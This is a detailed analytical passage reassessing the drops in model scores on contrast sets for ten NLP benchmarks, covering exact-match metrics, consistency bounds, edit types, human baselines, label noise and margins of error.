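Part of MC-TACO's large drop comes from its metric, exact match. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) defines exact match as correctly labeling every candidate answer to a question as likely or unlikely. The dataset has 13,225 candidates for 1,893 questions, or about seven each, and a model that mislabels one gets no credit for the question. Even a human expert scored only 75.8 on exact match.

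Exact match magnifies a drop because a model must label all seven candidates correctly. If it labels each candidate correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right with probability q⁷. An exact match of 38.0 then corresponds to q = 87%, and 14.0 to q = 76%, so a drop of about 12 points per candidate becomes a drop of 24 points per question. Mistakes on the same question are probably not independent, so these figures are rough, but the per-candidate drop would put MC-TACO much closer to the other benchmarks.

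The edits also made it impossible to score by giving every candidate the same label. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a program that labelled every candidate unlikely reached an exact match of 17.4%, and one that labelled every candidate likely reached 12.1%, so about 30% of the original questions must have candidates that are all unlikely or all likely. Every edited question has both likely and unlikely candidates, so neither program could get any of them right.

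None of the four measures corrects for guessing, which affects some benchmarks more than others. On NLVR2, random guessing scores 50% on both the original and the edited examples. LXMERT scored 26.4 points above chance on the originals and 11.1 points above chance on the edited examples, so it lost 58% of its advantage over guessing. The table's 20% makes the loss look much smaller. For IMDb, where guessing also scores 50%, the same calculation gives 22%.

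A drop on ROPES is hard to interpret as the loss of an ability, because the original score of 47.7 is weak evidence that the model could do the task at all. Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* that most ROPES questions have two sensible answers, such as "more" and "less", and their best model did little better than choosing between the two at random.

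The ROPES test set differed from the training data even before it was edited. Lin and colleagues noticed that a few prolific workers had written many of the questions, which raised scores when the same workers' questions appeared in both training and testing, so they used different workers' questions for the two. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) reports that noun phrases make up most of the training answers but less than half of the test answers, and recommends treating the test set as out-of-domain. The original ROPES score is therefore not an i.i.d. score like most of the others, and the model may already have lost some accuracy before the edits.

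### Which original examples?

The original scores also cover different sets of examples. For parsing, the 64.7 covers only the 150 pivots, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edits. DROP's 79.9 matches the score on the full hidden test set in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019), which introduced MTMSN. Quoref's 70.5 matches XLNet's score on the full test set in *Quoref* (2019). BoolQ's 86.1 cannot be a score on its 70 pivots, since 60 correct answers would give 85.7 and 61 would give 87.1.

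If the pivots in these three benchmarks were harder or easier than the average test example, the reported drop includes that difference as well as the effect of the edits. Gardner and colleagues do not report scores for the pivots alone, so the size of that difference is unknown.

A different choice of original score could change which benchmark comes first:

- The parser scored 78.95 on all prepositions in the original data. Measured from there, its drop would be 33 points, the largest of all. But this would be a poor comparison, because the editor deliberately chose ambiguous prepositions, which were hard for the parser before any editing.
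- Lin and colleagues reported an exact match of 55.5 for their best ROPES model, which is the model that Gardner and colleagues say they used. Starting from 55.5 instead of 47.7 would raise the drop from 15.2 to 23.0 points.
- Zhou and colleagues reported 43.6 for RoBERTa on MC-TACO. Starting from there would give a drop of 29.6 points and put MC-TACO ahead of DROP, although the two teams may have used different sizes of RoBERTa.

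Gardner and colleagues do not explain why the starting scores for ROPES and MC-TACO are lower. If those scores come from the pivots alone, they are the better baselines. Either way, the 1.7-point difference between the declines on DROP and MC-TACO is too uncertain to support a claim that DROP fell most.

### Why larger sets lower consistency

One wrong answer makes a whole set inconsistent, so adding more edits to each set can lower consistency or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

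Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive the limits. Suppose each set has b examples, including the pivot, and the model answers a proportion α of all examples correctly. Then

1 − b(1 − α) ≤ consistency ≤ α,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Consistency reaches the upper limit when the errors are packed into as few sets as possible, and the lower limit when every error spoils a different set.

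A model with 90% accuracy must have a consistency between 80% and 90% on pairs, but on sets of six its consistency can be as low as 40%. If errors are independent, expected consistency is accuracy raised to the power of the set size, which is 81% for pairs and 53% for sets of six. The same accuracy would therefore make a model appear far less consistent on the larger sets.

BoolQ and IMDb cannot be compared directly on consistency because an IMDb set has two members, while an average BoolQ set has almost six. If RoBERTa's errors on BoolQ were independent, its accuracies would make a set with a single edit consistent 61% of the time, and a set of average size only 17% of the time. Its actual consistency was 59.0%, so its correct answers must have clustered in the same sets. Some paragraphs were probably easier than others, and variation in set size could also have raised the figure. BoolQ's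 59.0% may well be a better result than IMDb's 77.8%.

IMDb's consistency is about as low as its two accuracies allow. BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits wrong. If no pair contained two errors, consistency would be 100 − 6.2 − 15.8 = 78.0%, almost exactly the reported value. This is unsurprising with only two possible labels, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one of them right. It can get both wrong only by giving each version the other's label.

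Gardner and colleagues take the high consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM as a sign that models already capture the relevant phenomena "relatively well". That fairly describes the accuracies, but consistency adds little support because both benchmarks use pairs and both models started above 90%, so consistency could not have fallen very far.

All-or-nothing scoring also lowers results on unedited data. For the original NLVR2 data, *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) paired each sentence with several pairs of photographs, some making it true and others false. Tan and Bansal reported that LXMERT classified 76.2% of the test examples correctly, but was right about every pair of photographs for only 42.1% of the sentences. A model given only the sentences scored 51.1% and 4.2% on the same two measures.

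LXMERT's consistency of 30.1 on the NLVR2 contrast sets is better compared with its 42.1 on the original groups than with its accuracy of 76.4. The contrast sets average about 3.1 examples and the original groups 3.5, so the contrast sets should be slightly easier to get entirely right, yet LXMERT scored 12 points lower on them. The groups differ in other ways, but this suggests that strict scoring is not the only reason for the low consistency.

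### Equal consistency, different behaviour

Parsing and ROPES both use pairs and have nearly the same consistency, 17.3 and 17.6. Johnson and Marasović show that this similarity is misleading by comparing each model with a hypothetical one that has the same number of correct answers randomly distributed across the pairs.

With n pairs and a correct answers, the probability that exactly c pairs are entirely correct is

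P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs. The next counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer, and the power of two counts which member of each of those pairs is correct. The denominator is the number of ways to place all a correct answers. With two pairs and two correct answers, for instance, there are six arrangements, and two of them put both correct answers in the same pair.

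Relative consistency is the probability that the random arrangement gives no more fully correct pairs than the model achieved. A value near 100% means that the model's correct answers come in pairs more often than chance would produce, and a value near zero means that they come in pairs less often. Johnson and Marasović calculated it for four of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency |
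|---|---|---|---|
| UD English | 55.3 | 17.3 | about 0 |
| ROPES | 40.1 | 17.6 | 97.8 |
| MC-TACO | 26.0 | 8.0 | 95.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 88.0 | 78.8 | 97.6 |

The calculation treats all examples as equally difficult. If some pairs are easy and others hard, correct answers will cluster even when a model has no particular tendency to be consistent, so the high values are less impressive than they look. The ROPES figure is also weaker because its accuracy is based on exact match, while its consistency counts any answer with an F1 above 80 as correct. If this looser rule raised the average accuracy by just two points, chance alone would produce a consistency of 17.7, eliminating the model's advantage.

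The parsing result is much more secure, because uneven difficulty would raise the value, yet it is still near zero. The percentages correspond to 97 correct originals and 69 correct edits, with both correct in 26 of the 150 pairs. If the correct answers were scattered at random, both would be correct in about 46 pairs. The parser got only the original right in 71 pairs, only the edit right in 43, and neither right in 10. It was right exactly once in about three quarters of the pairs, as expected of a parser that seldom changes its attachment when the words after the preposition change.

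## Which kinds of edit defeated the models, and why?

Gardner and colleagues published scores by type of edit for only two of the ten benchmarks, DROP and MATRES. The table adds a standard error to each score. This is roughly how much the score on a sample of that size typically differs from the score on a very large sample.

| Benchmark | What the edit did | Edits | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
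| DROP | Added reasoning steps | 38 | 67.5 | 7.6 |
| DROP | Inverted a meaning | 37 | 53.2 | 8.2 |
| DROP | Changed the order of events | 25 | 47.3 | 10.0 |
| MATRES | Changed the order of mention | about 196 | 66.5 | 3.4 |
| MATRES | Changed a tense | about 124 | 61.8 | 4.4 |
| MATRES | Changed a conjunction | about 96 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| MATRES | Other | about 40 | 61.8 | 7.7 |

Some MATRES edits appear under more than one type. The DROP error figures are calculated as if each answer were entirely right or entirely wrong. That is nearly true, because *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines the benchmark's F1 so that a wrong number scores zero.

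### What the samples can support

The best and worst DROP edit types are 20.2 points apart, with a standard error of about 12.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and more often if we pick the largest of three gaps. 100 edits are too few to establish the ranking, though it may well be right. Sorting all 947 edits would have reduced the standard error to about 4 points.

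The fall from MTMSN's original score of 79.9 is clearer. The score was 26.7 points lower on inverted meanings and 32.6 points lower on changed orders, both more than three standard errors. It was only 12.4 points lower on added steps, which could be chance. If the edits simply made questions harder, one would expect added steps to lower the score more than inverted meanings, because an extra step is more work for anyone, while "shortest" is no harder to understand than "longest". The comparison is imperfect, though, because 79.9 is not the score on the particular questions that each type of edit changed.

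The MATRES results don't support any ranking of edit types, because the largest gap between the named types is 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 6. Gardner and colleagues write that the model did "comparatively better" on order of mention than on conjunctions, but a second sample of the same size could easily reverse that result.

### Did MTMSN guess "2" and follow the passage?

Scores fell when the editors broke two patterns in DROP's questions, the frequent answer "2" and the chronological order of events. MTMSN may have been using these patterns as shortcuts, but this is an inference, because Gardner and colleagues did not report how many of its wrong answers were "2" or the event mentioned first.

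The way these models count makes the first shortcut plausible. NAQANet, which Dua and colleagues released with the benchmark, counts by picking one of ten categories, 0 to 9, rather than by adding up items in the passage, and training favours categories that are often right. MTMSN has a similar counting component. Dua and colleagues print four NAQANet errors, and in two of them the model answered "2" when the correct answers were 3 and 0.

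Dua and colleagues looked for artifacts and hoped that their results showed "relatively small biases". A model given only the questions had an F1 of 8.6. But it could only copy its answers from the question's words, and about 62% of the answers in the development data are numbers, so this check could hardly have detected a preference for "2". *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions (Full Thesis)* (2024) treats the preference as a real problem and leaves out every question with a numeric answer when testing on DROP and its contrast sets, because so many of these answers are common small numbers.

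Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested MTMSN on 6,848 DROP questions that ask for a number or a comparison. Its F1 was 78 on the intact questions and about 50 when they randomly shuffled the words of each question. Part of that 50 is legitimate, since a reader can often guess the question from a jumble of "years", "population", "decrease", "1100" and "10000". When they kept only the first two words, typically "How many", the F1 dropped to about 6. Guessing a popular number therefore added very little to MTMSN's score, and the popularity of "2" probably explains only a small part of the 25.7-point drop on the contrast sets.

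On questions about which of two events came first, MTMSN scored 47.3, slightly below the roughly 50 expected from guessing. But this average combines edits with different effects. A model that always picks the event mentioned first in the passage would still be right if the editor swapped the events in the question, but wrong if the editor swapped them in the passage or exchanged their dates. It would score 100 on some of these edits and 0 on the rest, and the average can't distinguish it from a model that guesses.

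Al-Negheimish and colleagues also gave the models comparison questions with unrelated passages. MTMSN still correctly answered 56 to 58% of the questions it had previously got right. Most of these questions seem to offer two options, so guessing would get about half right, and the result is weaker evidence of shortcuts than they suggest. NAQANet provides much stronger evidence. It still correctly answered 95 to 98% of the questions it had previously got right, so it was hardly using the passage at all. A question like "which group is larger: households or people?" can be answered from its wording alone.

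Much newer models have failed on similar questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on 100 generated questions asking which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small almost always named the first. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 worked out the correct order and then gave the earlier event as its answer. Because it ordered the events correctly, its failure is closer to those on DROP's inverted questions, where changing one word reverses what the question asks.

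### Why the MATRES types look alike

The MATRES edit types describe what the editor changed, but not whether the change made a shortcut fail. For instance, moving "once she was picked" to the front of the Collins sentence puts the events in chronological order, which should make the example easier for a model that relies on order of mention. Other reorderings do the opposite, so a single accuracy figure for all of them hides both effects.

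Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, separated these cases by grouping unedited MATRES examples according to whether the correct answer followed a pattern in the training data. RoBERTa-large scored 76.8 when the order of mention pointed to the right answer and 59.2 when it pointed to the wrong one. For tense patterns, the scores were 72.8 and 54.8. The model therefore scored about 18 points lower when either shortcut failed, which fits the lack of a clear difference between the types of edit.

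GPT-3.5, which had no training on MATRES, scored 85.8 on examples that followed the order of mention and 2.6 on examples that broke it, much like a program that always answers that events happened in the order of the text. But the two groups also differ in their correct answers, so a model that mostly answered "before" would show the same pattern. When Fang and colleagues gave every possible answer equal weight, RoBERTa did slightly better on the examples that broke the order of mention, 27.1 against 21.7, although that measure is unreliable when a group contains few examples of some answers.

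### The parser that rarely changed its mind

All the parsing edits were of one type, but the pairs themselves reveal a lot about how the parser failed:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 26 (17.3%) | 71 (47.3%) | 97 (64.7%) |
| **Original wrong** | 43 (28.7%) | 10 (6.7%) | 53 (35.3%) |
| **Total** | 69 (46.0%) | 81 (54.0%) | 150 |

The parser got both the original and the edited sentence right in 17.3% of pairs. Its accuracy was 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edits, so the figure would have been 29.8% if the two outcomes were independent, a gap of six standard errors. The parser was much less likely to get an edit right when it had got the original right (27%) than when it had got the original wrong (81%).

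Assuming each phrase can attach only to the verb or the noun, the parser kept the same attachment in the 114 pairs where it was right exactly once. It switched in the other 36, about a quarter of the total, and 26 of those switches were correct. These counts are approximate because a parser can also attach a phrase to some third word. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser is "almost always unable to change its attachment", which is slightly overstated, since the words after the preposition did sometimes change the attachment, though not often.

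The same calculation for IMDb gives an expected consistency of 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0%, close to the actual 77.8%. Even so, BERT's errors on the original and edited reviews appear to be related. If they were independent, BERT would have misclassified both versions of about five of the 488 reviews, but the published scores imply that it never did. The probability of that happening by chance is below 1%.

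In every inconsistent pair on IMDb, the model failed to change its prediction after the edit, and the same was true of most inconsistent pairs for the parser. The evidence for this comes from a handful of reviews. The problem was much larger for the parser, which changed its prediction correctly in 17% of pairs, compared with 78% for BERT on IMDb.

### "Demanded talks with"

Gardner and colleagues attribute the parser's behaviour to the three words that both sentences in a pair share, such as "demanded talks with". On their account, the parser has learned how strongly "demanded" and "talks" each attract "with", and it attaches the prepositional phrase to the stronger one. Whether the next words are "local US commanders" or "great urgency" has little effect. The counts fit this account but don't prove it. They do not report a direct test, which would change the verb or the first noun and check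 whether the attachment moved.

*A Rule-Based Approach To Prepositional Phrase Attachment Disambiguation* describes lexical association, a method by Hindle and Rooth from the early 1990s that deliberately uses this kind of preference. It estimates from a large body of text how likely "with" is to follow a given verb and a given noun, then compares the two. According to *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, this resolves about 80% of ambiguous cases correctly. Although the method would score about 80% on ordinary sentences, its consistency on the contrast pairs would be zero because it ignores the noun after the preposition.

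An ordinary test set rarely contains the same three words twice, let alone once with each attachment, so it doesn't expose the problem. A parser that attaches "demanded talks with" correctly in one sentence gets full credit, regardless of how it chose the attachment. Ambiguous phrases also make up a small part of any text, so errors on them have little effect on the overall score. Even a separate score for prepositions would not have revealed the problem, because the parser scored 78.95% on them in the original data, slightly higher than its 78.41% on all words.

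Gardner and colleagues doubt that traditional tests would ever find this problem, but such tests can at least identify the general area of difficulty. *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?* (2023) examined which grammatical labels English parsers confuse on ordinary test sets. The parsers most often confused the labels for phrases that modify a verb and phrases that modify a noun, largely because of prepositional phrases. This count shows that attachment is hard for parsers, but testing whether a parser responds to the noun that determines the attachment requires pairs of sentences.

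### What later parser studies add

*Joint Universal Syntactic and Semantic Parsing* (2021) reports a test of two newer BERT-based parsers on the same 150 pairs. One was trained on grammar alone and the other also on annotations of meaning. Both did clearly worse on the edited sentences, whether the edit moved the phrase from noun to verb or from verb to noun. This counts against the simplest explanation, a general bias toward attaching to nouns, because a parser with that bias would do better after a verb-to-noun edit. A preference that depends on the particular words can lower accuracy in both directions, since the natural sentences are more likely to match what a parser has learned from natural text. Training on meaning helped a little when the phrase moved from noun to verb. The published results don't include consistency, so we can't tell from them whether these parsers also tended to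 keep the same attachment after an edit.

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) provides weak evidence against the three-word account. The study took a parser with the same basic design and 100 ambiguous sentences, and used several methods to estimate how much each word contributed to the attachment. The important words tended to be the preposition, the verb or noun before it, and the noun inside the phrase, which the account says the parser neglects. But a word can influence a decision without being able to reverse it, and the 26 correct switches already suggested that this noun had some influence. Yin and colleagues also assumed from the start that a parser must rely on the noun, and judged their methods partly by whether they ranked it highly.

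Large language models appear to do better. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4 attached the phrase correctly in 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences, while the Stanford parser did so in 10, no better than guessing. These were single sentences, however, and GPT-4's 95% confidence interval of 76 to 99% includes the 80% that lexical association achieved on ordinary text without using the final noun.

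## Were the edited examples simply harder or noisier?

Even a model that understood the task and didn't rely on shortcuts would have scored lower on the edited examples if many of them were harder than the originals, had unclear answers or had the wrong gold label. Gardner and colleagues raised this explanation and tested it by answering some of the examples themselves.

### People on the same examples

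The researchers tested themselves on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, they answered at least 100 original test examples and one edited version of each, and scored their answers with the same metrics they used for the models.

| Benchmark | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
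| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 | 8.3 |

The last column roughly estimates how much of each drop remains after allowing for harder or noisier examples. The clearest case is IMDb, where BERT was half a point behind people on the original reviews and 9.7 points behind on the edited ones. Ambiguous reviews probably don't explain why the experts' edits were harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits, because people disagreed with hardly any more of the experts' labels.

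The subtraction assumes that added difficulty lowers human and model scores by the same number of points. This assumption matters most for Quoref, where people's errors grew from 4.8 to 11.6, a factor of 2.4, while the model's errors grew by a factor of only 1.5. If the edits instead divided everyone's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, the model would have fallen from 70.5 to about 48. It scored 55.4, so difficulty would explain the whole Quoref drop. The same calculation barely changes the other three differences (9.2, 3.3 and 11.3).

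The human samples are also small. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the human drop is about 6 or 7 points for IMDb, 8 for PERSPECTRUM and Quoref, and 12 for ROPES, where it is as large as the difference in the table. These margins are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the two answers in a pair were unrelated. The people also knew that most edits reverse the answer. Anyone who saw both versions of an example could have used that as a hint, which the models did not have.

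### The benchmarks with no human score

The benchmarks with the four largest drops (DROP, MC-TACO, parsing and NLVR2) have no human control, and neither do BoolQ and MATRES.

People score about 96 on the original DROP questions, according to Dua and colleagues, but nobody has measured how they score on the edited ones. Quoref is the closest comparison, because its editors also added reasoning steps to questions. If DROP's edits lowered human scores by 6.8 points, as Quoref's did, 18.9 points of the model's 25.7-point drop would remain unexplained. Human scores would have to fall to about 70 to explain the whole drop, which seems unlikely for questions about which of two battles came first or which touchdown pass was shortest.

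MC-TACO is harder to judge because exact match magnifies small differences. Zhou and colleagues' human expert scored 75.8 on the original questions, which corresponds to labelling about 96% of the candidate answers correctly if there are seven per question and mistakes are independent. If the edits made just two more candidates in a hundred debatable enough for a person to mislabel, that accuracy would fall to 94% and the score to about 65. This is plausible, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a man with "very healthy habits" might drink every other night. MC-TACO has the second-largest drop, but without a human score on the edited questions, the drop is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

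### How many wrong labels would it take?

For benchmarks with two possible answers, we can calculate how many wrong gold labels would produce the whole drop. Suppose a model's true accuracy is s on both the original and the edited examples, and a share e of the edited examples have the wrong label, at random. The measured score on the edits is then

t = s − e(2s − 1), so e = (s − t) / (2s − 1).

For wrong labels to explain the accuracy drops, 6% of the edited labels would have to be wrong in PERSPECTRUM, 11% in IMDb, 21% in BoolQ and 29% in NLVR2. For PERSPECTRUM, that is only about 12 of 217 labels, which is possible even though two people besides the editor judged each one. For IMDb it is unlikely, because people disagreed with only 6.1% of the edited labels, barely more than the 5.7% for the originals. The NLVR2 editors are also unlikely to have mislabelled nearly three in ten examples,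 since most of their edits changed a number, an object or a colour.

No one appears to have published an audit of the labels in the released contrast sets. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2023) lists IMDb among the datasets that researchers have searched for label errors, but those searches covered the original reviews.

A label can also be debatable without being wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. They cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. They point out that a model can learn from the training data how annotators usually settle such cases, and so outscore any individual person.

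If an expert editor settles debatable cases differently from the original annotators, a model's score on the contrast set could drop for a reason the human control would not detect. The model would lose the advantage of having trained on the original annotators' labels, which people never had. The effect would be strongest where labels depend on judgement, as in MC-TACO and PERSPECTRUM, and weakest where the answer is a count or a date.

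### Were the pivots typical test questions?

The size of each drop also depends on whether the original score comes from the pivots (the original examples that were edited) or from the whole test set. Parsing is the only task for which Gardner and colleagues explicitly say they used the pivots. For IMDb the two are the same, because they edited all 488 reviews in the test set they borrowed.

For three other benchmarks, the original scores were probably computed on the pivots, which makes it fair to compare them with the scores on the edits. A percentage based on a few hundred pivots can take only certain values, and all three scores fit. NLVR2's 76.4 corresponds to 366 correct answers on 479 pivots, MATRES's 73.2 to 175 on 239, and PERSPECTRUM's 90.3 to 196 on 217. An arbitrary score with one decimal place would fit the NLVR2 count about half the time and each of the others less than a quarter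 of the time, so all three would fit by chance about one time in 40. LXMERT's published NLVR2 scores also differ from 76.4, since Tan and Bansal reported 76.2 on the unreleased test set and *Cross-Modality Relevance for Reasoning on Language and Vision* (2020) lists a test score of 74.5.

On ROPES, the model scored 47.7 in the contrast-set paper, compared with 55.5 when Lin and colleagues tested it on the full test set or a random part of it. People scored 76.0, compared with 82.7. The two gaps are similar, at 7.8 and 6.7 points, which suggests that the pivots are harder than average and that the 47.7 was measured on them. If so, the drop is the published 15.2 points, not the 23.0 calculated from 55.5.

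Retraining the model could also explain the difference, but that seems less likely. *Towards Interpretable Reasoning over Paragraph Effects in Situation* (2020) reports that a very similar retrained model scored 55.2 on the test set. However, the retrained model scored nine points higher than Lin and colleagues' version on the development set, so ROPES scores can vary a lot between training runs.

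The original scores for DROP, Quoref and BoolQ appear to cover the full test sets. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the original MC-TACO score does too. Even the edited score of 14.0 doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 646, so the published figures are probably rounded to whole percentages.

### Hard pivots in DROP

The choice of original examples, or pivots, matters most for DROP because its scores fell the most. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that some of its pivots are much harder than the average question. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the DROP test set but only 61.7 on about 50 pivots to which the experts later added reasoning steps. GPT-4o saw these pivots unedited, so the edits cannot explain the 21.4-point gap, which is about three standard errors and therefore unlikely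 to be due to chance.

Gill and colleagues considered whether numerical answers caused the lower score, since a wrong number gets no partial credit. Such answers made up 77% of the small sample and 61.6% of the full test set. The team rejected this as the only cause, because a set of machine-written questions had even more numerical answers and was easier. The size of the difference supports their conclusion, since raising the share of numerical answers by about 15 percentage points can lower the score by at most about 15 points, and only if the model gets every numerical question wrong and every other question right.

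If the same gap applied to MTMSN, the model whose score fell 25.7 points on DROP's contrast set, it would have scored about 58.5 on these pivots instead of 79.9. It scored higher than that, 67.5, on the edits that added steps, so editing may have caused none of their apparent 12.4-point drop. These edits made up 38% of the sample that Gardner and colleagues sorted by type. Correcting for them alone would reduce the overall drop by about 8 points, to 17.6.

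Applying the correction to all of DROP's pivots would be wrong. Gill and colleagues also tested two other models, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, on the full set of pivots, and they scored 10 and 20 points higher there than on the small sample. The pivots for the other types of edit must therefore be considerably easier, and some may be easier than the average test question. If so, the published drop would understate the effect of those edits. The questions that are hard for MTMSN may also differ from those that are hard for GPT-4o. Only running MTMSN on the 623 pivots would show how hard they are for that model.

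*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by using only the pivots as the baseline for a later model, Flan-T5-11B. The model's score on the pivots was still notably higher than its consistency on every contrast set tested. But part of that gap is inevitable, because a model has to get the pivot right for a set to count as consistent. Comparing accuracy on the pivots with accuracy on the edits would be a better way to measure the drops.

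### Margins of error

PERSPECTRUM has the smallest drop and one of the smallest contrast sets. For a score t on n independent examples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(t(1 − t) / n),

with t written as a fraction. RoBERTa's 85.7% on 217 edited examples therefore has a margin of 4.7 points, about the size of the whole 4.6-point drop. If the original score comes from the pivots, the published figures also show how the drop arose. RoBERTa got only the original right in 25 pairs and only the edit right in 15. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the data do not clearly show that PERSPECTRUM's edits lowered the score.

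The formula is too optimistic for BoolQ. It gives a margin of 4.8 points for 339 edited questions, but these belong to only 70 sets. Questions in the same set are about the same paragraph, so a model that misunderstands the paragraph may get several of them wrong. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of edited questions per set and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same set. Here m is 4.84. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 2.9 times as large, the 339 questions carry as much information as 116 independent ones, and the margin grows to 8.2 points.

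A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for BoolQ. RoBERTa got every answer right in 59% of the sets, so all its errors on edited questions fell in the other 41%. If the sets were equal in size, it must have missed about 70% of the edited questions in those sets, which implies a correlation of at least 0.48.

The next table gives approximate margins for all ten drops. It uses a correlation of 0.5 wherever a set has several edits and treats scores on full test sets as exact.

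| Benchmark | Source of original score | Drop | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Full test set | 25.7 | ± 3.6 |
| MC-TACO | Unclear (pivots assumed) | 24.0 | ± 4.2 |
| UD English | Pivots | 18.7 | ± 13.6 |
| NLVR2 | Probably pivots | 15.3 | ± 5.3 |
| ROPES | Probably pivots | 15.2 | ± 4.3 |
| Quoref | Full test set | 15.1 | ± 4.3 |
| BoolQ | Probably full test set | 15.0 | ± 8.2 |
| MATRES | Probably pivots | 9.9 | ± 7.8 |
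| IMDb | Pivots (the same as the test set) | 9.6 | ± 4.1 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Probably pivots | 4.6 | ± 5.7 |

Nine of the ten drops are larger than their margins, although MATRES is close. Parsing has the widest margin because its drop is the difference between two large counts, the 71 pairs where only the original was right and the 43 where only the edit was right. Both could easily have differed in another sample of 150. The margins account only for which examples happened to be in the set, not for wrong labels, different editors or another training run.

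The contrast sets are large enough to reveal a drop of 15 points, but too small to rank models that perform almost equally well. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test examples. None of the ten contrast sets has more than about 1,000.

### Difficulty or an unchanged answer?

Comparing a model's answers within each pair also helps to separate difficulty from shortcuts. If an edited example is hard or has the wrong label, getting the original wrong should not make a model more likely to get the edited version right. If anything, a confusing passage should cause errors on both versions. But a model that keeps its old answer when the edit reverses the correct one will get the edited version right mainly where it got the original wrong.

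The parser was three times as likely to get an edited example right when it had got the original wrong than when it had got the original right. Harder sentences or random labelling errors would not produce this pattern. Difficulty is therefore least convincing as an explanation for the drop in parsing, although parsing has no human control and its drop has a wide margin of error.

*Competency Problems*, by Gardner and colleagues, identifies a possible source of the parser's preferences. They counted how often each combination of verb and preposition went with each attachment in one of the four collections of sentences used to train the parser. Many of the combinations that also occur in the contrast set favoured one attachment by a statistically significant or nearly significant amount. Some of these preferences reflect normal usage rather than a fault in the data. For example, "of" almost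 never attaches to "have" in modern English. Gardner and colleagues say only that these patterns could explain the low consistency.

The PERSPECTRUM results look more like ordinary difficulty. RoBERTa classified 87% of the edited examples correctly when it had classified the original correctly, and 71% when it had not, as one would expect if some arguments are hard to classify however the claim is phrased. The 71% figure comes from only 21 pairs, but there is no sign that RoBERTa tended to keep its original answer after an edit.

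### Success on a contrast set

Even a perfect score on a contrast set would not show that a model had mastered the task, because the edits cover only a few of the inputs near each original example. Gardner and colleagues therefore write in the contrast-set paper that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

If a model got all 217 edited PERSPECTRUM examples right, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1.4% on edits that the same experts might have written for the same kinds of pivots. This bound doesn't cover edits the experts didn't think of, which is where an undetected gap is most likely to be. Gardner and colleagues reply that ordinary test sets, challenge sets and adversarial examples have the same limitation. They are right, which means contrast sets improve on an i.i.d. test set but don't guarantee that a model has no gaps.

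### The experts' choice of phenomena

Bowman and Dahl object to benchmarks written entirely by experts because researchers tend to write examples of phenomena they already study. Such examples help diagnose a known weakness, but they can set the wrong priorities for a field. The parsing set illustrates the risk, since it tests only prepositional phrase attachment, a textbook problem.

They are more favourable to contrast sets, which they call a promising compromise. Crowd workers provide a broad range of examples, and experts then fill the gaps they notice. This only partly answers the objection, because the edits may be narrow even when the pivots are broad. The overall score therefore also depends on the mix of edits. MTMSN scored 54.2 on DROP's edited questions, but the sorted sample suggests it would have scored nearer 67 if the editors had only added steps, and nearer 47 if they had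 only changed the order of events. Neither figure would be a better estimate of the model's general ability to answer such questions.

### A different distribution

Another objection is that any edited test set differs from the training data, so a model may fail because the test is unfamiliar. Bowman and Dahl make a related argument against test sets built from examples that existing models get wrong. Low scores on such a set are guaranteed, so they are weak evidence of what the models can do. This criticism applies less strongly to contrast sets, because their editors did not select for failure and kept most of each pivot's wording. But the editors intended to change the distribution, because the original one had systematic gaps.

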